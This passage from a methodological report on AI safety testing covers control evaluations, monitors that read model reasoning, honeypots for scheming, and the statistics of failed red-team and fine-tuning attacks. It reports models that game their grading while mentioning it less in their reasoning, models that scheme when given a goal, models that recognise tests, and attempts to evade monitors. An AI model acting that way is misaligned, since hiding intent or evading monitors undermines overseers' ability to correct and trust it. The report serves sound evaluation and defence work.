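METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticised the lack of such training in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "Uncertain" about this claim, the only one of Anthropic's four main claims that it didn't accept. It objected that the evidence on the model's ability to conceal its behaviour was limited and was gathered without strong elicitation such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. Anthropic's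 main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself was a small survey of its employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform as a determined attacker, because nobody had asked it to act as one during that time.

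### A stand-in that thinks out loud

Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the stand-in writes down its plan and the real model wouldn't, the monitor will look better than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and its monitor. The experiments also measured the effect of showing the monitor the agent's reasoning.

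Training can change how much a model writes down. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's findings from a small training run in which the scoring had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high marks without doing the task properly. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

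The run wasn't part of any model that Google released, and exploiting a scoring flaw is very different from sabotage. But it gives testers a reason to check that the stand-in reveals no more in its reasoning than the real model does. They can also report the monitor's catch rate with and without access to the reasoning, to show how much the rate depends on that access.

### Would it attack, and could it succeed?

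In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, in which Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Researchers call such tests honeypots.

This is good news about how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't test the monitoring. If a model never attacks, the monitor has nothing to catch, so the test can't show what would happen if the model were hostile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes AI control among the safeguards and covers the assessment of the model's alignment in its own section. A developer needs both kinds of evidence, since a well-behaved model may become less so after further training.

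The tester's effort also affects honeypot results. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind researchers report that earlier Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. When the automated tester acted as a red team, the rate rose to as much as 8%. A developer that used only the standard tester would have reported about a third of the rate that a more determined tester could find.

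A model may also behave well because it has noticed the test. The same researchers found that Gemini sometimes recognised a scenario as an evaluation, which typically made it act more safely but occasionally less safely. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. METR criticised Anthropic's honeypots because it expected that Opus 4.6 could tell they were artificial. Anthropic had disclosed that some of these tests used small samples and relied largely on an older model, Opus 4.5, for grading.

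Google DeepMind researchers tried to make the opportunities more realistic by placing them in real internal code for alignment research. *AutoHoney*, another Google DeepMind paper, extends the approach to four codebases in everyday use. Its stand-ins were ordinary models given a conflicting goal through instructions or material left in the code. How often they schemed depended strongly on whether they had a goal, how serious the threat to it was and how broad their task was, but little on urgency. Having a goal mattered more than its content, and even the goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming.

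These choices affect the result so strongly that a sabotage rate means little unless the testers report what they told the stand-in. A model that sabotages 30% of the time after heavy encouragement could be more trustworthy than one that does so 5% of the time without any.

The UK AI Security Institute tests separately whether a model will start an attack and whether it will continue one. In the first test, it checks whether the model sabotages safety research without prompting. In the second, it gives the model earlier reasoning and actions in which sabotage has already begun, and checks what the model does next. It has run both tests on four Claude models, including early, pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The second test bypasses a model's reluctance to start, but the model may still stop, so the test doesn't measure the most a committed saboteur could achieve.

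### How many chances the model gets

When the model is the attacker, the number of attempts it gets depends on the defenders as well as on the model. A model that works inside a company can lose its access after one failed attempt if someone notices and acts, whereas a person who downloads a model's weights can fail a thousand times without anyone knowing.

Suppose the monitor catches each attempt with probability $c$, and the model can make $m$ attempts before anyone responds to the first alarm. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through unnoticed is

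$$1-c^m.$$

If a monitor catches 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 5% if the developer reacts before a second attempt, 40% if the model can make ten attempts first, and 92% if it can make fifty. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases, so an evaluation that reports only its accuracy misses this difference in risk.

Real attempts aren't independent. If the monitor has a blind spot, several attempts may get through for the same reason, and if it has none, later attempts may add little risk. The results should still include the reaction time. Anthropic's risk reports distinguish asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, from interventions that block an action before it takes effect. For asynchronous monitoring, a developer should say how long the review takes and how much the model can do in the meantime.

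A stand-in should also get more attempts in the test than the real model would get in deployment. Otherwise the testers will have too few results to estimate $c$, and they may miss a weakness that appears only once in a hundred attempts.

### How hard the red team tried

People still do much of the work in a control evaluation. They design the attacks, train the stand-in and look for gaps it missed. Their time is a measure of how thoroughly they have searched the defence for weaknesses, and testers can report it in person-days, as they would for a misuse test.

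David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to internal information and help from Anthropic's staff (METR, 2026). Rein found several new vulnerabilities. METR says that none severely undermined the major claims in the Opus 4.6 report, and that some have since been fixed.

Three weeks is about 15 person-days, or 3% of the 500 that the hypothetical small group could put into a misuse attack. But Rein started with inside knowledge that outside attackers would spend months trying to get, so the percentage understates how strong a test this was. The number of discoveries is more informative. If one person finds several new weaknesses in three weeks, others probably remain, and a fourth week might have been worthwhile. Finding nothing new in three weeks would have been stronger evidence for the defence.

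Fixing a weakness makes the system safer but also makes the test out of date, because the red team attacked the earlier version. Testers should therefore report how many times the defenders revised the oversight and whether the red team then tried new attacks on the final version. Repeating the old attacks is a weak check, just as TAR's resistance to a rehearsed attack was weak evidence about new ones.

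The result also applies only where the oversight is running, so even a perfect monitor score would not cover agents that nobody is monitoring. Mowshowitz lists an instance of such agents among the disclosures in Anthropic's August report. They were unrestricted and had access to sensitive resources.

### Adding a margin

Testers can't be sure that their stand-in matches the real model, so they need some margin for error, which they can get by giving the stand-in an advantage. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting a monitor's attention. It told the model to try and gave it a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't read. Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models, and Anthropic described the result as an "approximate upper bound" on the model's performance.

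METR disagreed because it expected that more training could raise the score. The hidden scratchpad gives the stand-in an advantage over a real model with visible reasoning, but nobody knows whether that advantage outweighs the lack of training. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

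The other way is to set a stricter pass mark. Heron's developer, for example, might decide that it can tolerate a saboteur getting past the monitor in 10% of attempts, and require the stand-in to succeed in no more than 5%. It could then report the following:

A copy of Heron, trained for sabotage and told how the monitor works, got past it in 20 of 400 attempts. Two engineers spent 30 working days on the attacks. The defenders revised the monitor twice, and the engineers attacked the final version.

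The stand-in evaded the monitor 5% of the time, half the allowed rate, so Heron's oversight passes. It would fail if the real Heron could evade the monitor more than twice as often as the stand-in.

An evaluation needs a pass mark before anyone can add a margin to it. METR noted that Anthropic didn't say, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without that, a reader can't tell how close Opus 4.6 came to failing.

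The margin can also disappear when the developer trains a better model. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic's report lists the assumptions that must hold for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because another developer's safeguards might be less thorough than the ones Anthropic had tested.

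## What a failed attack proves and when to stop

In the last example, Heron's stand-in got past the monitor in 20 of 400 attempts, so the developer could estimate a success rate and require a margin. If all 400 attempts had failed, the estimate would be 0%, and doubling it would give no margin. The developer would then need to know how high the true rate might be, and whether the attackers were good enough for their failure to count as evidence.

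### What zero successes rule out

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 400 failures, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be higher, but it would then produce 400 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

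*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.6%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. A model that answers 1% of such requests harmfully would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to all 520, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

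The testers also have to count successes and attempts correctly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cut-off could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. A test with no successes according to one judge may therefore have five according to another. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, warns that a timeout or delivery failure isn't evidence that the target resisted. Likewise, a fine-tuning run that crashes shouldn't count towards $n$.

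### Hundreds of attempts can be one trial

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but the runs in a fine-tuning attack are rarely independent. A team tries a learning rate and uses the result to choose the next one. If it has misunderstood the defence, hundreds of its runs may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. By that count, the 40 runs that *TamperBench* gives each kind of attack are one trial, because the software uses earlier results to pick later settings.

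A second trial starts from scratch with a different operator or random seed. For a skilled attack, different people are better than a new seed, which reshuffles the data but doesn't correct the team's mistaken ideas.

Counted this way, three failed campaigns only lower the upper limit on the success rate to 63%, so a fourth could still have a better than even chance of succeeding. (With so few trials, the exact formula is necessary, because $3/n$ would give 100%.) Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns. At the hypothetical small group's 500 person-days each, those campaigns would take 29,500 person-days, more than the state programme's entire effort.

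Prompts in a benchmark can overlap too, because test writers often produce many variations on one request. The usual correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

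Kaur gives an example in which the unit of counting matters. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but its testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate the harm rate per prompt but not per response, because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

### How much a failure should change your mind

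The upper limit takes no account of skill: three failures by beginners give the same 63% as three failures by specialists. To include skill, testers need two rates. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it appears to succeed against a safe one. After $n$ independent campaigns have all failed, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

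$\Lambda$ is the probability of the failures if the model is unsafe, divided by their probability if it is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. The table starts from even odds and shows the chance that the model is unsafe after each failed campaign.

| Failed campaigns | $q_1=0.9$, $q_0=0.1$ | $q_1=0.9$, $q_0=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
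| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23% |

The attackers in both columns break 90% of unsafe models. Those in the second column also appear to break 85% of safe models, so they rarely fail on either kind. Five of their failures are weaker evidence that a model is safe than one failure in the first column. Readers therefore need to know how often an attack appears to break safe models, as well as how often it breaks unsafe ones, to judge how strongly its failure suggests that a model is safe.

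Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the formula, but they show why a good campaign can provide much more evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of requests. If it gives none on the 520 AdvBench prompts, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls only from 50% to about 43%. One failed campaign from the first column provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer.

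However, the 0.1% in the table holds only if the three teams fail independently. Teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools may miss the same weaknesses. Suppose one unsafe model in 20 has a weakness that none of their methods can find, while $q_1$ is still 0.9 overall. After three failures, the chance that the model is unsafe is then about 6%. More campaigns of the same kind won't lower it, but a team with a different approach might.

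### Estimating the two rates

Testers can estimate $q_1$ by running the campaign on positive controls. If it succeeds on ten out of ten, the 95% lower limit on $q_1$ is 74%, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. Using 74% instead of 90% in the first column raises the final figure from 0.1% to 2.3%. To be confident that $q_1$ is at least 90%, testers would need 29 successes in a row, each from an independent campaign on a suitable control. Taylor and colleagues made ten models for their two games and had one team look for underperformance. They write that this was too little for any statistical guarantee.

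Even a well-measured $q_1$ can be too high for the real target, because the attack is less likely to expose a model that recognises the test and holds back in a way the controls didn't.

$q_0$ is harder to estimate for fine-tuning than for prompting, because training can create an ability as well as reveal one. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a family of puzzles in an invented programming language. It solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved nearly all the test puzzles, which weren't in its training set. If solving these puzzles had been a dangerous skill, a tester might have concluded that the model had been hiding it.

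How much this matters depends on what "safe" means. If a developer is testing whether unlearning removed some knowledge, a safe model is one that no longer has it, and any attack long enough to reteach it will have a high $q_0$. With a threshold of 50, the 200-step attack succeeded only on the earlier control version of Heron that was hiding the ability, while the 2,000-step attack succeeded on both control versions. The shorter attack is therefore the better test of whether Heron was hiding something.

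If the developer wants to know whether an attacker could make the model dangerous by any means, teaching counts as a success. A model is then safe if no attack within the budget can push it above the threshold, so an attack on a safe model can appear to succeed only through measurement error. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 45% has about a 13% chance of getting more than 50 of 100 questions right by luck, and the chance is higher if the team keeps the best of many runs. But the larger uncertainty is usually $q_1$, the chance that this team would find a winning attack if one exists.

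When testing for hidden knowledge, testers can keep $q_0$ low by training on facts that don't help answer the test questions, as Deeb and Roger did. The cut-off also matters, because treating every 10-point rise as proof of hiding would have wrongly flagged honest models in the game run by Taylor and colleagues.

If testers can't measure $q_0$ well, Kaur recommends using an upper limit, which may understate how informative the failed attack is. Leaving $q_0$ out means assuming it is zero, the value most favorable to the developer.

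### How much compute a success takes

These calculations treat each campaign as a success or a failure, whatever it spent. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose a risk-compute curve, which shows how the success rate rises as an attacker uses more compute. They attacked language models with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten attempts at each. For each number of attempts $k$, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded, $R(k)$, and the average compute spent per request, $C(k)$. The compute needed for a 50% success rate is

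$$C_{50} = \min\{C(k) : R(k) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The table gives some of their results for three kinds of prompt attack. One uses ready-made templates, one has another AI model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and one uses the target's weights to search for text that gets past its refusals.

| Target | Attack | Success within ten attempts | Compute for 50% success (trillion operations per request) |
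|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | Templates | 100% | 9 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | Search using weights | 100% | 59 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Templates | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Templates | 94% | 23 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Rewriting | 42% | Never reached |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Search using weights | 31% | Never reached |

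The first two attacks have similar success rates, but one takes more than six times as much compute. The two Qwen models also have similar success rates, although the larger one takes nearly three times as much compute to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the last two results as "infinite", which means only that ten attempts weren't enough. Of those two attacks, rewriting achieved about seven times as much per unit of compute as the other.

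The curves for two models can also cross. When the team attacked two versions of another Qwen model by rewriting prompts, the original resisted better at low budgets, but the version with extra safety training resisted better at high ones. Testing at a single budget would have made one version look safer without showing that the ranking depends on the attacker's budget.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and don't need perfect robustness. That is sensible, but none of these models comes close. The most expensive attack took at most 10 GPU-hours for all 200 requests, or three GPU-minutes per request, which costs 15 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. A sixfold difference in cost won't deter anyone when both costs are this low.

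### Drawing the curve for fine-tuning

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates can be compared only if both measure the same thing accurately. A rate that counts the best of many responses, for example, isn't comparable with one that scores a single response. They limit their analysis to prompts because attacks that use fine-tuning or access to the weights need a different setup.

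A prompt attacker has to work on each request, while someone who fine-tunes a model does the work once and can then ask it anything. For fine-tuning, a graph of attack progress should therefore show the total compute used in a run on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis can show the share of independent runs that have pushed the dangerous score above the threshold while keeping the model useful.

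Suppose testers run the same 2,000-step attack ten times on each of two new versions of Heron, and it has a 90% success rate against both. Half the runs have succeeded by step 100 against the first version, but only by step 1,500 against the second. The second version therefore takes 15 times as much training to break. At the *Deep Ignorance* price of about 2 cents a step, that is $30 instead of $2.

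The 50% point can overstate the effort an attack needs, because the attacker can abandon a slow run and start again. If 10% of runs succeed within 50 steps and 50% within 1,000, restarting after every 50 steps takes at most 500 steps on average. Letting every run go to 1,000 steps takes more than twice as many. If $F(b)$ is the share of runs that succeed within $b$ steps, the tester should find the lowest value of $b/F(b)$ as well as the 50% point.

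A simpler curve shows the model's score instead of the success rate. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps of LoRA training. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights originally scored 64.8%, and a standard unlearning method reduced this to 38.9%. After 25 steps of training, the score was back up to 61.0%. The paper's own method, LOCUS, slowed the attack, but after 100 steps the model scored 58.4%, within seven points of its original score. The curve stops too early to show how soon it would have regained the rest.

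A curve of this kind also needs a baseline. Deeb and Roger point out that the time a model takes to relearn has no natural one, so 300 steps is neither fast nor slow by itself. The curve for a similar model that never had the knowledge can serve as the baseline, as in the earlier comparison of Heron's two versions.

### Scoring the whole training run

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reduce a fine-tuning curve to a single number. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end with the same score. Their tamper resistance integral averages two quantities, multiplied together, over a run of $T$ steps:

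$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,U(t)\,dt.$$

$S(t)$ is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $U(t)$ is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. The two researchers ran four attacks of 500 steps on each of 11 models and tested the models every 100 steps. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scored highest, at 0.358, although it had no added defence against tampering. A Llama model with TAR had lost most of its general ability, so it scored lowest. The paper reports its score as both 0.145 and 0.161, either of which would put it last.

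They also found that models didn't become steadily more dangerous or less capable. Some partly recovered before getting worse again, so a tester who looked only at the end of the run might catch a model during a recovery and think it safer than it was.

The rankings are only weak evidence that one of the defences helped. A Llama model with that defence scored 0.321, and an undefended one scored 0.316. Halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, much more than the 0.005 gap between the two models. The models were also different releases of Llama.

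A more basic problem is that the formula rewards a model for staying useful to its attacker. Suppose fine-tuning leaves one model with 65% accuracy on both biology and general questions, while a self-destruction defence reduces another to 25% on both. At that point in the run, the dangerous model scores $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.23$ and the useless one scores $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$, so the defence could work as intended and still score badly.

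An average is also the wrong measure of what an attacker can get, because the attacker can save a copy when the model is most dangerous and ignore the rest of the run. Testers should report the worst checkpoint alongside the integral, and test more often than every 100 steps when the score is changing quickly.

### When to end a campaign

A **fixed budget** is the easiest stopping rule to state and check. If testers commit to 1,000 steps and run all of them, nobody can accuse them of stopping when the result looked good. The result supports claims only about attacks up to that size. A 500-step budget, for example, would have missed most of TAR's failures at 1,000 steps. The same budget can also test one model more severely than another, since Rosati and colleagues showed that the number of steps an attack needs can depend on how a model's weights are written. Testers should base the budget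 on the attacker's resources rather than on a round number from other papers.

Testers can instead stop at a **plateau**, when more training no longer improves the attack. This saves money on hopeless attacks, but an attack that has stalled can still improve later. In the puzzle experiment, Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for partial solutions, then only for complete ones. For about 450 steps of the second stage, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, despite making 768 attempts per step, or nearly 350,000 in total. Its success rate then jumped to almost 100%. A tester who checked at step 200, doubled the run to 400 and saw no improvement would have stopped just before the jump.

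*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such jumps. When a model trains on a mixture of easy and hard problems, its success on the hard ones can stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. During the flat period, training on the easier problems keeps improving internal features that the harder ones need, so the attack is making progress that the score doesn't show.

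Sometimes a curve is flat because the attack is badly designed. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions from the start, the model never produced one, so training had nothing to reinforce. More steps wouldn't have fixed this, but rewarding partial solutions first did. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used attacks designed on a small Qwen model on a larger one, success levelled off at 15%. That plateau doesn't show how well an attack designed for the larger model would do. Before relying on a plateau, testers should change the method and extend at least one run well past the point where it seemed to stop improving.

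A third rule is to continue until the attack succeeds on a **positive control**. This catches attacks that don't work at all, but one success on one control gives a 95% lower limit on $q_1$ of only 5%. The control may also be easier to unlock than the target. Success on a control shows only that the attack can uncover an ability, not that it is long enough to teach one. Under this rule, Heron's developer could have stopped at 200 steps because the attack had unlocked the control, and the graduate student would still have pushed Heron over the threshold with 2,000 steps.

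If testers can't afford the attacker's full budget, they can use **extrapolation** from smaller attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) relates the success rate $\rho$ of attacks on text classifiers to the attack compute $\kappa$. In a simplified form, with constants $c$ and $a$ that the tester estimates from the data,

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^a.$$

The forecast is very sensitive to $a$. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, reaching 50% takes about 1,000 times as much compute when $a$ is 1, but about a million times as much when $a$ is 0.5. A tester who has run only a few small attacks may not be able to tell these values apart. A smooth formula also can't predict a jump like the one in the puzzle experiment.

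Adding a margin helps if it covers the right kind of attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Suppose models like Heron gain 4 points on the laboratory test each time their developer doubles the training compute. Using 5 to 20 times more compute would then add 9 to 17 points, raising Heron's score from 38 to between 47 and 55. With a threshold of 50, the developer couldn't confidently call that a pass.

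The student's 63 was higher still. The institute's list of techniques includes better prompts, tools and choosing among several answers, but not fine-tuning, so a margin based on it may be too small for an attacker who can change the weights.

### How many campaigns to run

These rules decide when to end one campaign. Kaur derives the number of campaigns from the cost of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe model would be $L$ times as costly as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to $L$. Starting from odds of $O$, the failed campaigns must therefore bring the likelihood ratio down to

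$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

With even odds and an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, $\Lambda$ has to be at most 0.01. Campaigns with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$ reach this after three failures, but if $q_0$ is 0.85, they need 12. The developer should measure these rates rather than guess them. Ten successful controls give a lower limit of 74% for $q_1$, and at that rate the campaigns with $q_0=0.1$ need a fourth failure. For a catastrophic weapon, $L$ could be far more than 100, and three teams with the same blind spot could never provide enough evidence.

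## What a report of the attack budget should contain

Readers can't make these calculations unless the developer publishes the inputs. To judge what three failed campaigns prove, readers need to know who ran the campaigns, what the attackers tried and whether the same attacks had ever worked on another model. Most of this information is already in the testers' logs, so developers rarely need to run new experiments to provide it.

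### The list, filled in for one test

Suppose the company behind Heron has learned from the graduate student's attack. It plans to publish the weights of a new 7-billion-parameter model, Heron 2, but first runs the 40,000-step programme outlined earlier. The left column lists what the company should report, and the right column gives invented answers for this example.

| What to report | Heron 2 |
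|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Three people with two months to spend, two of whom have trained models for a living |
| Access | All the weights and a full description of the safeguards |
| Model version | The exact weights planned for release |
| Kinds of attack | Five standard kinds of fine-tuning, one designed for these safeguards and two attacks that need no training |
| Training method | Full fine-tuning and LoRA on example answers and papers, with no reinforcement learning |
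| Runs and settings | 50 short runs, each with different settings, and 14 longer ones |
| Training steps | 40,000 in total, 4,000 in the longest run |
| Batch size and sequence length | 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens |
| Tokens | Up to 1.3 billion in total, up to 131 million in the longest run |
| Unique examples | 7,600 from public papers and 400 written by a biologist |
| Compute | 136 GPU-hours, costing $800 |
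| Staff | Two engineers and a biologist for 40 working days each, costing $72,000 |
| Use of the model in the test | One answer per question, with no web search or documents |
| Dangerous score | 31% before the attacks and 43% after the best one, on 400 questions |
| General ability | 62% before the attacks and 58% after the best one |
| Positive controls | The attacks unlocked two of three, and failed on a model hiding a single narrow ability |
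| Stopping rule | Use all 40,000 steps, whatever the early results |
| Pass threshold | 50%, chosen before the first run |

These entries support the following claim: **two engineers and a biologist with Heron 2's weights, 120 person-days, 8,000 training examples and 40,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning did not raise its score above 50% when it answered from memory.**

The claim doesn't cover reinforcement learning, or an attacker who gives the model a textbook. Because the control failed, the company also can't rule out that Heron 2 is hiding one narrow ability. With 400 questions, the margin of error on the best score is about plus or minus five points, so 43% passes with a little room to spare. On Heron's old 100-question test, the margin would have been about ten points, making the same score much less convincing.

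### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

Compute accounts for about 1% of the cost of testing Heron 2, so a developer that reported only GPU-hours would make a $73,000 test look like an $800 one. A large computing bill can also make a test look more thorough than it was, because it may come from one engineer repeating a bad attack.

If a report omits the model version, readers can't tell whether the developer tested the model it released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* discloses that OpenAI's researchers attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss, and warns that the scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which used the release version. Readers therefore know not to make much of a difference of a point or two.

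The number of steps means little without the batch size and sequence length. Readers also need to know whether any training examples came from the test itself.

The report should state any limit on how long the model can work during the test, which is easy to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. A developer that stopped at the lower limit and didn't report it would have made the model look far less capable.

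The institute recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budget limits, and is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. A flat curve still needs an explanation because, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), extra compute may not help with the task, or the rules of the test may prevent the model from using it well.

The report should give the range of settings tested, because otherwise 64 runs could mean 64 different attacks or one attack repeated 64 times. It should also list the kinds of attack that the testers chose not to try. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence that locks a small part of the model, states that it excludes attacks that remove, replace or retrain the locked part because they would cost substantially more than ordinary fine-tuning. That limit is fair if the report says how much those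 attacks would cost, but an attack that costs ten times as much as a $20 one is still only $200.

The report should include the figures for general ability, since a pass may depend on which attacks the testers excluded. If an attack on Heron 2 had reached 55% but reduced the model's general ability by 11%, a 10% limit on that loss would have excluded the attack, and readers should know about it.

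The control result is probably the most damaging thing to omit, because without it readers cannot tell a strong safeguard from a weak attack. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known abilities but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on those models.

The report should also state the stopping rule, especially if it isn't a fixed budget. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. That is sensible for a finished model, but a score can hold steady during training and then jump, as it did in the puzzle experiment. A developer that uses such a rule should report how stable the score had to be and for how long.

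### Existing templates

Two published templates cover much of this list. One is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, what data the developer used for any fine-tuning and how hard it tried to get past the safeguards. One of the paper's example answers reports 240 person-hours of red-team work over six weeks.

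They also ask for a forecast of how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation. The forecast should cover the next three to six months for most models, and also the next 12 to 24 months for open releases. Readers could use it to judge how long a pass is likely to remain valid.

Kaur's template has 22 entries and mostly covers statistics, such as the number of independent trials and the attack's success rate on a positive control. It has no entry for compute, training data or staff time. Neither template specifically lists the number of training steps, so a developer could complete both and readers still might not know how large a fine-tuning attack was.

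McCaslin and colleagues designed their criteria for benchmarks and warn that they aren't sufficient for red-teaming. The criteria also cover only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a weak test. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see that the test was weak.

### How the three practices differ

Capability elicitation, backdoor research and control evaluations tend to leave out different parts of the budget. The table shows the usual pattern in the work covered so far, though some studies depart from it.

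| | Capability elicitation | Backdoor research | Control evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The model and the test questions | The trigger and the planted behaviour | The task, the monitor and the restrictions |
| Varied | Attack method, settings, training data | Model size, planting effort, removal method | Attack strategy, the stand-in's instructions, what the monitor can see |
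| Reported | Scores before and after, often the number of steps | Number of poisoned examples, how often the backdoor works before and after | How often the monitor catches the stand-in |
| Often omitted | Staff time, cost of data, results on positive controls | Staff time, failed attempts at planting, how much knowing the trigger helped | How well the stand-in matches the real model, reaction time, pass mark |

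Staff time is hard to find in all three, although it is often the largest cost. The best recent example to copy comes from a control evaluation, in which METR stated that one named researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

Researchers in each area could also borrow methods from the others. Elicitation researchers could report the effort behind their controls as carefully as the best backdoor studies report how they planted the backdoor, because any attack looks good against a control that is easy to break. Backdoor researchers could adopt the utility constraint from tampering research, so that a removal method gets no credit if it ruins the model. Control evaluators could use positive controls to test the red team, by giving it a monitor with a known blind spot and checking whether the team finds it.

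### What developers disclose now

Casper and colleagues based their finding about gpt-oss on a survey that included ten language models, the most-downloaded 2025 release from each of ten leading developers as of October 2025. Six developers reported filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, but only OpenAI reported a tampering test. The survey found no reported tampering tests for the image and video models it covered. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have run tests they didn't report.

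Little seems to have changed since then, given the lack of published tests for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. One hopeful sign is that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, co-wrote the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues. They recommend that developers judge open models by what fine-tuning could bring out, and set lower warning levels for open models than for closed ones. Readers can check whether Z.ai's next model report follows this advice.

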